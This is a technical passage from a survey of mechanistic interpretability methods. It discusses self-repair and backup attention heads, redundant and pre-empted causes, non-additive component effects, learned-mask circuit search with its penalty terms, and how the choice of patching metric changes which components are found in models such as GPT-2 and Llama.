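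They selected heads by direct effect on the logits and used mean values, while these measurements include effects through later heads and use matched prompts, so the comparison doesn't refute their list. It does show that the label "backup head" covers heads that react quite differently to the same failure. A head's response may also depend on how many name movers fail. Head 10.10 has a small but clear cross-interaction with head 9.9 alone (+0.050 ± 0.009), while its cross-interaction with all three name movers together is indistinguishable from zero (−0.015 ± 0.016).

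### Self-repair in a larger model

Self-repair is the tendency of later components to make up for the loss of an earlier one. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused it in GPT-2. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for it in a language model trained without dropout, which had 7 billion parameters and the architecture of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They tested the model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured the logit of the model's own top prediction minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

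1. For each attention and MLP layer, the researchers calculated the direct effect at the last token, which is how much the layer's output adds to the metric without going through later layers.
2. They replaced one layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts, one at a time, and averaged the results.
3. They recalculated the direct effects of all later layers. The sum of the changes is the compensation.

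For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would cause. Without compensation, it should do at least that much damage, and often more, because later layers may depend on the ablated layer's output.

Two processes contributed to the compensation. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 began to contribute more, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that regrows its heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the answer was missing. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two processes restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that directly adds 2.0 to the logit would then appear to add only about 0.6 in a patching experiment. The relation between direct effect and compensation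 was tightest at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance and almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

This matches the behaviour of head 10.7. In both models, part of the recovery comes from a component that suppresses the answer, but suppresses it less when there is less to suppress.

The experiment shows that self-repair does not require dropout, though dropout may still strengthen it in GPT-2. It does not show which heads within a layer compensate or whether the same heads compensate in other contexts. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components and that a network therefore benefits from tolerating such failures.

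When compensation grows with the direct effect, noising underestimates the largest contributors the most, which can distort rankings. Ablation scores mix the contribution of the layer that produced an output in the intact model with that of the layers that would have produced it otherwise, and McGrath and colleagues also ask which of these deserves the credit.

### Redundant causes and broken chains

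Mueller relates these failures to old problems in the philosophy of causation. Noising relies on the counterfactual definition of a cause, which gives odd results in at least three kinds of cases.

*Overdetermination.* Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so by the definition neither rock broke it. Similarly, if two neurons in a network both excite a third, and either is enough to bring it close to its maximum, removing one makes little difference. Mueller imagines a neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help predict country names. The two may look interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts, but more varied prompts would show how they differ.

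In an example of *pre-emption*, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy hadn't thrown. Mueller's example in language models is backup heads. He writes that ordinary ablation would find the first cause and miss the substitute. That is true only if the substitute is imperfect, because with a perfect one, ablating the first cause has no effect and ablation misses both. Name mover 9.9 is an intermediate case, since noising it does some damage, but far less than expected from its effect under denoising.

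One event can cause a second, and the second can cause a third, without the first causing the third. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking. The boulder did not cause the hiker to survive. The same can happen in a network. Suppose neuron B copies neuron A, and the output is B minus A. Changing A changes B, and changing B alone changes the output, but changing A has no effect on the output because B changes by the same amount.

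Mueller expects most causal chains in neural networks to be unreliable in this way. A chain from A through B to the output holds if A can set B to any value and every path from A to the output runs through B. The whole residual stream may be such a bottleneck, but individual heads and neurons rarely are.

A method that keeps only components with an effect on the output will therefore miss some steps leading to an important component. Mueller found an example in how Pythia-70M, a small model, continues numbered lists. An earlier study had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number and apparently has no inputs. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the output. The new circuit contained features for particular numbers in the earliest layer, then features for sequences of numbers, then features for increasing sequences.

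### What group ablation can fix

Ablating groups helps with some of these problems, provided the experimenter knows which group to ablate.

| Case | Noising one at a time | Noising the group | Another remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | Misses every cause | Reveals the joint effect if the group includes all the causes | Denoise one at a time |
| Pre-emption | Understates or misses the first cause, misses the substitute | Reveals the joint effect | Ablate the first cause, then test the rest again |
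| Broken chain | Misses A, finds B | May show nothing | Use B's activation as the metric |

Overdetermination is harder to search for than pre-emption, where the experimenter can start from a known component. When two heads are perfectly redundant, neither has an effect that would draw attention to the other, so the experimenter may have to search through the model's pairs of heads, of which GPT-2 small has 10,296.

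Mueller, like Heimersheim and Nanda, therefore recommends testing in both directions and keeping a component if removing it (noising) harms the behaviour or inserting it (denoising) produces the behaviour. This method finds two redundant heads without testing any pairs, but it fails when redundancy and dependence occur together. Suppose a behaviour requires head R and at least one of heads P and Q. Noising P has no effect because Q still works, and denoising P has no effect because R is still corrupted. The same is true of Q, so the method finds only R, through noising. Denoising P together with R restores the behaviour, so the experimenter has to find R first and then test the other heads alongside it.

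In the broken chain, ablating A and B together leaves the output unchanged, just as ablating A alone does. If the metric measures only the output, ablating any group of components will fail to reveal A's influence on B.

Group ablation also moves the model further from how it normally operates. If a head becomes important after three others are ablated, its importance is evidence of what the damaged model can do, which may differ from what the intact model does.

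It is still unclear how common the extreme cases are. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when an effect has several causes, each usually makes a measurable difference. The greater-than MLPs, for example, overlap, but each still has a sizeable effect alone.

### How far effects depart from additivity

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, tested whether the effects of pairs of components in GPT-2 small are additive. They patched every pair among the 36 heads of layers 6, 8 and 9 on sentences about gender bias, and every pair among the 12 MLP layers on sentences about professions. They then subtracted the two single effects from each pair's joint effect. For some pairs the joint effect was larger than the sum of the single effects, and for others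 it was smaller.

They present this as evidence against earlier papers by Syed, Hanna, Shah and their colleagues, in which linear approximations had worked well. The result contradicts exact additivity for this model and these metrics. A linear approximation could still be adequate if the departures from additivity are small compared with the single effects, but the paper presents the departures as colour maps without discussing their sizes. An approximation can also identify the strongest single heads and still predict the effect of a set of heads poorly.

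Some of the non-additivity comes from the metric, which is the factor by which patching changes a ratio of probabilities, minus 1. Suppose two components each multiply the ratio by 1.5. Each scores 0.5, but together they multiply the ratio by 2.25 and score 1.25, which is 0.25 more than the sum of their separate scores. On a logarithmic scale, the two effects add exactly. The metric's contribution must be small for the heads, because the best single head scores only 0.105, and two such heads together would exceed the sum of their scores by about 0.011. For components with stronger effects, the metric could account for most of the non-additivity.

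A result from a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B, is harder to explain by the metric. Yan and colleagues ranked its 512 heads by their scores when patched alone on WinoGender, a set of sentences that test for gender bias, and then patched the best ones together. The score fell from 0.450 for the top 10% of heads to 0.416 for the top 20%, 0.400 for the top 30% and 0.366 for the top 40%. If most of the added heads have positive scores alone, the combined score should have risen whether their effects add or multiply. However, the test used only 44 sentences, and on the larger WinoBias set the same model's score rose from 0.279 to 0.415.

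### Choosing which groups to test

Four runs per pair of prompts are enough for a first check of a candidate set: one with nothing ablated, one with the set ablated, one with everything else ablated, and one with both ablated. These runs exposed the −2.52 in the IOI circuit. They also show whether the rest of the model behaves differently once the set is ablated.

The experimenter can then compare the set's joint effect with the sum of its single effects, which have usually been measured already. A joint effect well above the sum suggests redundancy, and one well below it suggests that the components depend on each other, although components that harm performance can reverse either interpretation. Even when the joint effect is close to the sum, large cross-interactions may be cancelling out, as they do among the IOI heads. Testing all pairs within a set of 26 heads takes 325 further runs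 per pair of prompts, which is practical for a small model. Repeating the single-head measurements outside the set while the set is ablated may also reveal substitutes that don't appear otherwise.

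## Searching for a set with partial interventions

Pairwise and group tests need a candidate set to start from, and in a model with hundreds of heads the experimenter first has to find one. Yan and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. A mask $m$ has one entry for each of the model's $N$ components, equal to 1 if the experimenter replaces that component's activation and 0 otherwise. With $\ell(m)$ as the average metric over the prompts, the problem is

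$$\max_{m \in \{0,1\}^N} \ell(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i m_i \le S ,$$

where $S$ is the largest number of components that the experimenter will accept.

In the experiments on attention heads, one prompt is "The technician told the customer that she", and the replacement activations come from the same sentence with "he". The metric measures how much the patch changes the ratio between the probabilities of two continuations, "had completed the repair" and "could pay with cash". A score of 0.2 means the patch raised this ratio by 20%. As in Vig and colleagues' work, the patch replaces only the heads' attention weights.

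### The cost of testing whole sets

Even in GPT-2 small, there are about $10^{19}$ ways to choose 14 heads, far too many to test. Yan and colleagues therefore compare their method with three shortcuts. (A run here means one patched pass over all the prompts.)

- Top-k selection measures every component alone and keeps the $S$ best. It takes $N$ runs.
- Greedy selection starts with the best single component. It then tests each remaining component together with those already chosen, adds the best one, and repeats. The paper puts the cost at $NS - S(S+1)/2$ runs.
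- Random selection tries 1,000 random sets of size $S$ and keeps the best.

For 40% of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads, which is 154 heads, top-k needs 384 runs and greedy selection about 47,000. (The formula counts one run too few at each step, since the first step has $N$ candidates and not $N-1$. This adds only 154 runs.)

Top-k selection ignores interactions between components. Greedy selection accounts for interactions between a new component and those already in the set, but it can still miss components that matter only together. Suppose that replacing heads P and Q together raises the score by 1, replacing either alone does nothing, and replacing head R raises it by 0.3. With $S = 2$, the best set is P and Q. Greedy selection picks R first, after which adding either P or Q doesn't help, so the total increase is only 0.3.

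### Mixing two activations

Gradient descent can adjust all the entries of a mask at once, but only if they can change gradually. Yan and colleagues therefore let each $m_i$ take any value from 0 to 1 and compute the component's new activation as

$$\bar h_i = (1 - m_i)\, f_i(\bar g_i) + m_i\, h'_i .$$

Here $h'_i$ is the replacement activation, $f_i$ is the component's ordinary computation, and $\bar g_i$ is its input in the patched run. The first term is the component's own response, which reflects any patches in earlier layers.

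Suppose a component's own response is 2 and the replacement is 6. With $m_i = 0.25$, its new activation is $0.75 \cdot 2 + 0.25 \cdot 6 = 3$. If a patch in an earlier layer changes the component's own response to 4, the new activation becomes 4.5. With $m_i = 1$, the new activation is 6 in both cases.

The equation also gives the gradient. A small increase in $m_i$ moves the activation towards the replacement, so by the chain rule

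$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial m_i} = \left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \bar h_i}\right)^{\!\top} \big(h'_i - f_i(\bar g_i)\big).$$

One backward pass through the model gives this slope for every component. The compute needed for each step therefore depends on the size of the model, but hardly on the number of candidate components.

The mask's starting values affect which components the search favours. In the example with P, Q and R, suppose the score of a mixed mask is $m_P m_Q + 0.3\, m_R$. If all entries start at 0, the slopes for P and Q are zero, and gradient ascent favours R, as greedy selection does. If all entries start at 0.5, the slopes are 0.5 for P and Q and 0.3 for R. Yan and colleagues start at 0.5 so that the search can move each entry in either direction. In this example, starting at 0.5 also reveals the pair P and Q, which single replacements miss.

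### Two meanings of "soft intervention"

Researchers call this mixing a soft intervention, but the term has an older meaning in causal theory. In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines use income to illustrate the difference between hard and soft interventions. A hard intervention, which they call structural, would assign incomes at random, so that a person's income no longer depends on education or family background. A soft intervention, which they call parametric, would add $10,000 a year to whatever people already earn, so that income still depends on its usual causes. They describe the two as opposite ends of a continuum.

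The mask equation fits this older meaning when $m_i$ lies between 0 and 1. The component still responds to its inputs, but its response is scaled by $1 - m_i$. There is no intervention at $m_i = 0$, while at $m_i = 1$ the response disappears and the intervention is hard.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a soft intervention, which replaces a component's mechanism with another function, from an "interventional", which is a rule that turns the old mechanism into a new one. The mask equation is an interventional because it contains the old mechanism $f_i$. A second hard intervention on a component erases the first, whereas partial replacements accumulate. Applying $m_i = 0.5$ twice with the same replacement leaves a quarter of the component's own response, the same as applying $m_i = 0.75$ once.

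In mask learning, "soft" usually means only that mask entries can be fractions during the search, which allows gradients to be computed. The usual reasons for soft interventions in causal research don't apply here, because the experimenter controls every activation and already knows the graph. Eberhardt and Scheines recommend soft interventions where hard ones are impossible, unethical or too expensive, and prove that, under certain assumptions, a single experiment with simultaneous soft interventions can reveal the whole causal graph.

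*Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) describes soft interventions as useful for discovering structure but less useful for determining effects, because a variable's other causes stay active. A mixed mask has a related limitation. The component keeps part of its own response, so the score doesn't measure the effect of fully replacing it.

### What a value of 0.5 means

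A mask entry of 0.5 means that the patched run uses an equal mixture of two activations. It doesn't mean that the component is half as important as one with an entry of 1, or that it has a 50% chance of belonging to the circuit. The value also depends on the penalty for large masks and on when the search stops.

A mask with fractional entries can score well even if the set obtained by rounding it scores poorly. Suppose a head's output $h$ is −1 in one run and +1 in the other, and a later unit computes $1 - |h|$. With a mask entry of $m = 0.5$, the head's output is 0 and the unit's value is 1. Rounding the entry to 0 or 1 makes the unit's value 0. The fractional mask scored well because mixing the two runs produced an activation that neither prompt produces. The choice of replacement activations can cause the same problem.

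Redundancy can have a similar result without any abnormal behaviour. Suppose replacing either head A or head B is enough, and the score is $\min(1, m_A + m_B)$. Entries of 0.5 and 0.5 give the full score of 1 and have the same sum as entries of 1 and 0. But a rule that selects only entries above 0.5 selects neither head, and the score falls to 0.

The search therefore has to end with entries close to 0 or 1, and the final score has to come from the rounded mask.

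### The penalty and its tipping point

The procedure that Yan and colleagues use has five steps:

1. Set every entry of the mask to 0.5.
2. Take a batch of prompts, run the model on the original and altered versions, and then do a patched run with mixed activations.
3. Compute a loss, which is the transformed metric $1/(1+\ell)$ plus a penalty.
4. Change the mask by gradient descent to reduce the loss, and set any entry that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest limit.
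5. After each pass through the data, select the components with entries above 0.5. Stop if there are at most $S$ of them. Otherwise continue, with a penalty that grows from one pass to the next.

The penalty is

$$\text{reg}(m) = \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i (1 - m_i).$$

The first term makes every replacement costly, which keeps the set small. The second is zero when an entry is 0 or 1 and greatest when it is 0.5. To find out which way the penalty moves an entry, take the derivative:

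$$\frac{\partial\, \text{reg}}{\partial m_i} = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 - 2\lambda_2 m_i .$$

It is zero at the tipping point

$$m^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}\right).$$

Below $m^*$ the slope is positive, so gradient descent on the penalty alone lowers the entry towards 0, while above $m^*$ it raises the entry towards 1. One of the paper's settings is $\lambda_1 = 0.0001$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.001$, which gives $m^* = (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55$. The table shows the penalty and its slope for a single entry, both in units of 0.0001.

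| Entry $m_i$ | Penalty | Slope | Direction of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11 | Stays at 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.125 | 6 | Down |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | Down, weakly |
| 0.55 | 3.025 | 0 | Neither |
| 0.75 | 2.625 | −4 | Up |
| 1 | 1 | −9 | Stays at 1 |

At the starting value of 0.5, the penalty's slope equals $\lambda_1$ whatever the value of $\lambda_2$. A component's entry rises at first only if replacing more of its activation improves the transformed metric at a rate greater than $\lambda_1$. The threshold counts entries between 0.5 and 0.55 as selected even though the penalty is lowering them.

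If $\lambda_1$ is at least as large as $\lambda_2$, the tipping point is at 1 or above, so the penalty never raises an entry and only the metric can keep a component in the set. Yan and colleagues also set both weights to 0.001 on several GPT-2 models and found that nearly all entries still ended at 0 or 1.

They increase both weights gradually because a strong penalty at the start hurt performance. They also write that large enough weights guarantee a sparse, binary mask. This guarantee is weak because a penalty that overwhelms the metric from the start selects nothing. Every entry starts below the tipping point as long as $\lambda_1$ is positive, so such a penalty drives them all to 0. In practice, the experimenter has to tune the weights to get a useful set of the desired size, since $S$ appears only in the stopping rule. In the paper's test on GPT-2 small, the search found no sparse solution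 without the first term and scored lower without the second, which supports including both.

### An earlier learned mask

The method builds on *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023), in which Davies, Nadeau and colleagues looked for the components of LLaMA-13B that retrieve a variable's value. A typical prompt is "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =". Their 1,640 candidates were all the attention heads and whole MLP layers, which they patched only at the last token. Their mask uses the opposite convention, so 1 means no replacement.

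The target components had to meet two requirements. If their replacement activations come from a prompt with a different value of x, the model should give that prompt's answer. If the activations come from a prompt with a different operation, such as subtraction, the model's answer should stay the same. Components that write the finished answer would meet the first requirement but not the second, because the finished answer depends on the operation.

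The table gives the accuracy on test problems, counting only the first digit of the answer. The search used addition and subtraction, so the multiplication problems test whether the result generalises.

| Mask | New value: answer changes | New operation: answer stays | New value, multiplication | New operation, multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% |
| Ten components, first requirement only | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% |
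| Ten components, both requirements | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% |

With only the first requirement, the search selected ten MLP layers, most of them late in the model. With both requirements, it selected nine heads, mostly from the middle layers, and one MLP layer. Both sets have ten components, and the first set scores higher on the first requirement, so the difference in what they do shows up only when they are tested on the second requirement.

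Davies and colleagues used what they call an $\ell_{0.5}$ penalty to keep the set small. They reported that rounding the mask usually made little difference, which they credited to the penalty. Yan and colleagues disagree, based on tests with attention heads and the WinoGender sentences. They found that the average of $m_i(1 - m_i)$ didn't settle at zero under the older method, so many mask entries were still fractions and rounding them changed many activations substantially. They also found that the method reached only certain sparsity levels.

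Their explanation is that the older penalty discourages large entries but has no term against fractions. In its usual form, such a penalty sums $\lambda\sqrt{m_i}$ over the entries, where $m_i$ is the replaced share. Its slope, $\lambda/(2\sqrt{m_i})$, is positive everywhere, so it never pushes an entry up towards 1. It does favour choosing one of two interchangeable heads over splitting between them, because two entries of 0.5 add about $1.41\lambda$, while entries of 1 and 0 add only $\lambda$. It fails when the metric keeps a single entry near the middle of its range.

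The two reports concern different tasks and metrics, so both may be right. The published comparison of fractional entries also shows the older method at only one penalty strength, 0.00001, whereas Davies and colleagues used 0.03 with a metric on a different scale. When Yan and colleagues applied their own method to the arithmetic task, they found two MLP layers and eight heads, five of which were also in the older set.

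### Results on attention heads

GPT-2 medium is the largest model on which Yan and colleagues could compare all the methods. These are the scores on WinoGender, with time measured on one graphics card:

| Method | 10% of heads | 20% | 40% | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.138 | 0.153 | 0.173 | 7.23 |
| Top-k | 0.191 | 0.201 | 0.205 | 2.76 |
| Greedy | 0.208 | 0.224 | 0.237 | 357.28 |
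| Learned mask | 0.203 | 0.218 | 0.233 | 1.56 |

With 20% of the heads selected, the learned mask achieved about 97% of greedy selection's score. Greedy selection took 357 minutes to select 40% of the heads. By the formula for the number of runs, it reaches 20% after a little over half of them, or about 200 minutes, which is roughly 130 times as long as the learned mask took.

These times agree with the run counts. Top-k took 2.76 minutes for 384 runs, or 0.43 seconds each, and at that rate 47,000 runs would take about 340 minutes. For GPT-2 large, greedy selection of 40% would take about 166,000 runs. At the speed of top-k on that model, that would take a day and a half on WinoGender and four days on the larger WinoBias set. The paper leaves out experiments that took more than two days and reports no greedy results for any larger model.

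| Model | Top-k, 20% | Learned mask, 20% | Top-k, minutes | Learned mask, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.041 | 0.044 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.159 | 0.171 | 9.46 | 2.43 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.175 | 0.190 | 29.38 | 3.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.042 | 0.046 | 13.01 | 3.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.416 | 0.444 | 10.31 | 1.90 |

Top-k is faster for GPT-2 small, but the learned mask is faster from GPT-2 medium on, and its speed advantage grows with the number of heads. Its advantage in score doesn't clearly grow at this sparsity level. It stays between 7% and 9% of the top-k score from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 XL, although Yan and colleagues write that the gap widens with model size. The timings may also leave out part of the time a user would need, because the learned mask requires suitable penalty weights and the paper doesn't report whether the times include the search for them.

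On the larger models, nobody knows how far the learned mask falls short of the best possible set. An exact check is feasible only for $S = 1$, where testing each component alone finds the optimum. The learned mask matched the optimum in most such tests on the smaller models and came slightly below it on one (0.012 instead of 0.013).

With 10% of Llama-3.2-1B's heads selected on WinoGender, the learned mask scored 0.366 and top-k scored 0.450, so the gradient search missed a better set. This contradicts the paper's claim that its method beats top-k for every model and sparsity level. At 40%, the learned mask's score on the same model jumps to 2.449, which raises questions about the metric as well as the search.

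### Heads and neurons in one search

A search over heads and individual neurons together tends to select almost only neurons. GPT-2 medium has 24,576 candidate neurons in this study and only 384 heads, and the neurons' combined effect on the metric is much stronger than the heads'. Yan and colleagues therefore treated each layer's neurons as one component, as Davies's group had done.

Another solution keeps the individual neurons. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) uses one mask for heads and another for neurons, each with its own penalty, normalised so that the larger group doesn't dominate. Both solutions require deciding how many neurons should count as much as one head. The ratio of heads to neurons in the final set partly reflects that decision, so it is poor evidence about which kind of component matters more.

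### Other ways to learn a mask

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) instead uses binary masks throughout the search, fully replacing exactly $k$ heads in each patched run. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the search uses a straight-through estimator, which computes the output with the binary mask but updates the underlying scores as though the mask varied smoothly. This avoids the loss from rounding the mask at the end, but the gradient is only approximate because it comes from a smoother function than the one the model computed. The resulting sets contained between 2.8% and 4.2% of the heads in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

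*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) also uses a straight-through method, adding random noise to the choice of heads during training. It sets each selected head's output to zero. The study ranks the heads by their learned scores, then chooses how many to include. It settles on 80 after tests on separate prompts, as a compromise between correcting wrong answers and preserving performance on ordinary prompts.

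Arora and colleagues build the ranking into the training itself. Their method, Matryoshka attribution, looks for components to keep and replaces the others, so it asks which components are enough to preserve a behaviour. Each component has a score $s_i$, and every training step draws a random number $k$ of components to keep. The share of its own activation that component $i$ retains is

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k,$$

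where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant $c_k$ makes the shares add up to $k$. Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With $k = 1$, they keep about 71%, 25% and 4% of their own activations. With $k = 2$, they keep about 96%, 75% and 29%. Every share grows with $k$, so the sets for different sizes fit inside one another like Russian dolls.

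Since the shares always add up to $k$, the method needs no penalty to keep the set small. One training run gives an ordering for every size, whereas the penalty-based mask methods the paper tested needed separate training for each. Trying many sizes with those methods took about 50 times as much computation. The shares are fractions during training, but the evaluation uses binary masks.

Learned masks are also mathematically related to gradient-based attribution, which estimates a component's effect by multiplying the difference between its two activations by the slope of the metric. The derivative of the mask equation above has the same form. Arora and colleagues prove that the first training step of their method gives a version of this estimate. Later steps recompute the slopes while the other components are partly replaced, so the scores can adjust to interactions. *Distributed Sparse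 Interventions in Language Models* (2026) combines the two approaches, using gradients to choose an initial set of neurons and then refining the set step by step to account for their interactions.

Matryoshka attribution leads the public ranking of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. The score is the area under a curve that plots faithfulness against the share of components kept. A faithfulness of 1 means the kept components produce the full model's logit difference, so a method whose selected sets matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the kept components produce a much larger logit difference than the full model.

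Arora and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add a second measure, based on how often small sets still favour the right answer. Integrated gradients, which average the slope along a path between two inputs, come close to their method on this measure and sometimes beat it. Neither Arora's group nor Yan's tested the other's method. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library with thirteen algorithms for finding circuits, should make such comparisons easier.

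### High scores and mechanisms

After rounding, the score comes from complete replacements, so the experimenter can say how much replacing these components changed the metric on these prompts. As Yan and colleagues acknowledge, gradient descent doesn't guarantee finding the best set of that size. Repeating the search with different penalty weights and starting values is sensible, as is running top-k when there is enough compute. In the Llama case, these checks would have found the better set.

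Even the best-scoring set can leave out much of the mechanism, because a search for the highest score excludes every component whose replacement lowers it. Yan and colleagues report that about half of the heads or neurons in each model together raise the metric and the other half lower it. In the IOI circuit, a search for the heads whose loss does the most damage would leave out the negative name movers, as the ranking by signed NIE did. To find them, an experimenter also has to search for the heads whose loss most improves performance.

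Several sets may also do equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits for copying a sequence of tokens, using separate groups of common and rare tokens. The circuits had different connections, but connections found for one group worked nearly as well on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to at least three groups recovered 99% or more of a full circuit's accuracy. The differences are therefore weak evidence that each group has a specialised mechanism. A learned mask returns only one such set, and its score doesn't show how many others would work as well.

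## Choosing the metric and transforming it

Searching for the best set of components and ranking single heads both select whatever scores well on the metric, whether or not the metric measures the behaviour the experimenter had in mind. Changing the metric can change which heads are selected, and it can make two heads that seemed to cooperate seem redundant.

### What each metric can detect

Let $r$ be the right answer, $r'$ a chosen wrong one, and $P$ the model's probabilities for the next token.

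| Metric | Formula | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $P(r)$ | The right answer against the whole vocabulary |
| Log probability | $\ln P(r)$ | The same, on a logarithmic scale |
| Log-odds | $\ln \frac{P(r)}{1-P(r)}$ | The right answer against everything else combined |
| Logit difference | $\ln \frac{P(r)}{P(r')}$ | The right answer against one wrong answer |
| KL divergence from the clean run | $\sum_v P_{\text{clean}}(v) \ln \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(v)}{P(v)}$ | Every token in the vocabulary |
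| Accuracy | 1 if $r$ is the top prediction, otherwise 0 | Only which token comes first |

An invented model with a three-word vocabulary illustrates how much results can differ between metrics. Each row below the clean run shows the output after a different patch.

| Output | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.79 | 0 |
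| Patch that favours "the" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 1.79 | 0.25 |
| Patch that exchanges "John" and "the" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Patch that favours "Mary" | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 3.81 | 0.31 |

The logit difference does not detect the patch that favours "the", even though the model no longer answers with a name. The probability of "Mary" does not detect the exchange. KL divergence detects all three patches, but it is largest for the one that improves the answer. It is therefore a good metric for testing whether a patch changes the output, but not whether it improves the answer.

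Heimersheim and Nanda mention KL divergence in connection with harmful heads, such as the negative name movers. With a metric that only rewards the right answer, a researcher can find half of the helpful components, leave out all the harmful ones, and appear to have recovered the full behaviour. KL divergence penalises the overshoot caused by leaving out harmful components, but it also tracks variation that is not of interest.

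When metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Components' outputs add up in the logits (normalisation aside), so a component can change the logit difference by a fixed amount. The effect of that change on a probability depends on the rest of the model. If only "Mary" and "John" are possible, a head that adds 2 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary" raises her probability from 50% to 88% when the difference starts at 0, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% when it starts at 4.

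| Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Change in probability | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0.002 to 0.018 | 0.016 | 1.98 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.269 to 0.731 | 0.462 | 1.00 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.982 to 0.998 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The head does the same thing in each row, but on the probability scale it looks about thirty times as important in the middle row as in the other two. Heimersheim and Nanda show this effect in GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produces a jump in probability, and after that layer the log probability hardly changes.

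Log probability has this problem only near 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of Llama 2, uses log-odds to avoid it. A rise from 99% to 99.9999% changes the log probability by only 0.01 but the log-odds by 9.2. Log-odds also don't require choosing a wrong answer to compare against, which is convenient when a question has many. But unlike the logit difference, they can't cancel out the effect of a component that promotes names in general.

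Another option is to report both logits and probabilities, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) does when patching models that answer multiple-choice questions. Logits reveal components that push an answer below the average token, an effect that softmax compresses into probabilities near zero. Probabilities help separate a change in the answer tokens from a shift across the whole vocabulary, and allow comparisons between models whose logits have different ranges.

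Accuracy is better suited to a final check than to a search for components. Most behaviours have many contributors, and measuring accuracy credits only the one that pushes the answer over the threshold. The choice of metric was part of the dispute over the direction in GPT-2 small's layer 8 MLP, where patching nearly halved the logit difference but reversed few predictions. These results are compatible because halving a large logit difference can still leave the correct name ahead. Makelov and colleagues argue that the logit-based figure better reflects how well a patch works.

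### When damage looks like recovery

The logit difference can produce false positives in denoising. When the corrupted prompt has its own correct answer, the corrupted run usually gives that answer a high probability. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch which merely damages the model, moving its output towards uniform, will lower that probability and raise the logit difference.

The error can be large. Researchers often rescale the logit difference so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1. If the corrupted prompt makes "Mary" the repeated name, GPT-2 small prefers "John" there about as strongly as it prefers "Mary" on the clean prompt. Call the two logit differences $-L$ and $L$. A patch that wrecks the output completely and makes all tokens equally likely has a logit difference of 0, so its rescaled score is

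$$\frac{0 - (-L)}{L - (-L)} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The model now favours neither name, yet the patch appears to restore half of the behaviour. The problem is visible in the probability of "Mary", which was about 0.03 in the corrupted run and is 0.00002 in a uniform distribution over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.

### Components that probability hides

In denoising, probability has the opposite weakness, because it can miss harmful effects. Zhang and Nanda compared three metrics on the IOI task, using token replacement at the second "John". All three detected the same number of S-inhibition and induction heads. Logit difference and KL divergence also detected both negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, while probability detected only 10.7.

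The reason is simple arithmetic. The corrupted run gives the original right name an average probability of 0.03. A probability can't fall below zero, so no head can have an effect lower than −0.03. The threshold for detecting a harmful head, two standard deviations below the mean effect, was

$$0.003 - 2 \times 0.015 = -0.027.$$

A head therefore had to lower the probability from 0.03 to 0.003 or less to fall outside the ordinary range. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, which cut the average probability by almost three quarters but was still within that range.

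How far the probability can fall depends on the corruption. With Gaussian noise, the corrupted run gave the right name a probability of 0.13, and using probability as the metric detected both negative name movers. With three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and the metric detected neither, although the logit difference still detected both. Zhang and Nanda recommend against probability for this reason.

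Noising largely avoids the floor on this task, since the clean run starts at about 0.48 and can move in either direction. But probability also has a ceiling. If a model answers with a probability of 0.99, removing a harmful head can add at most 0.01.

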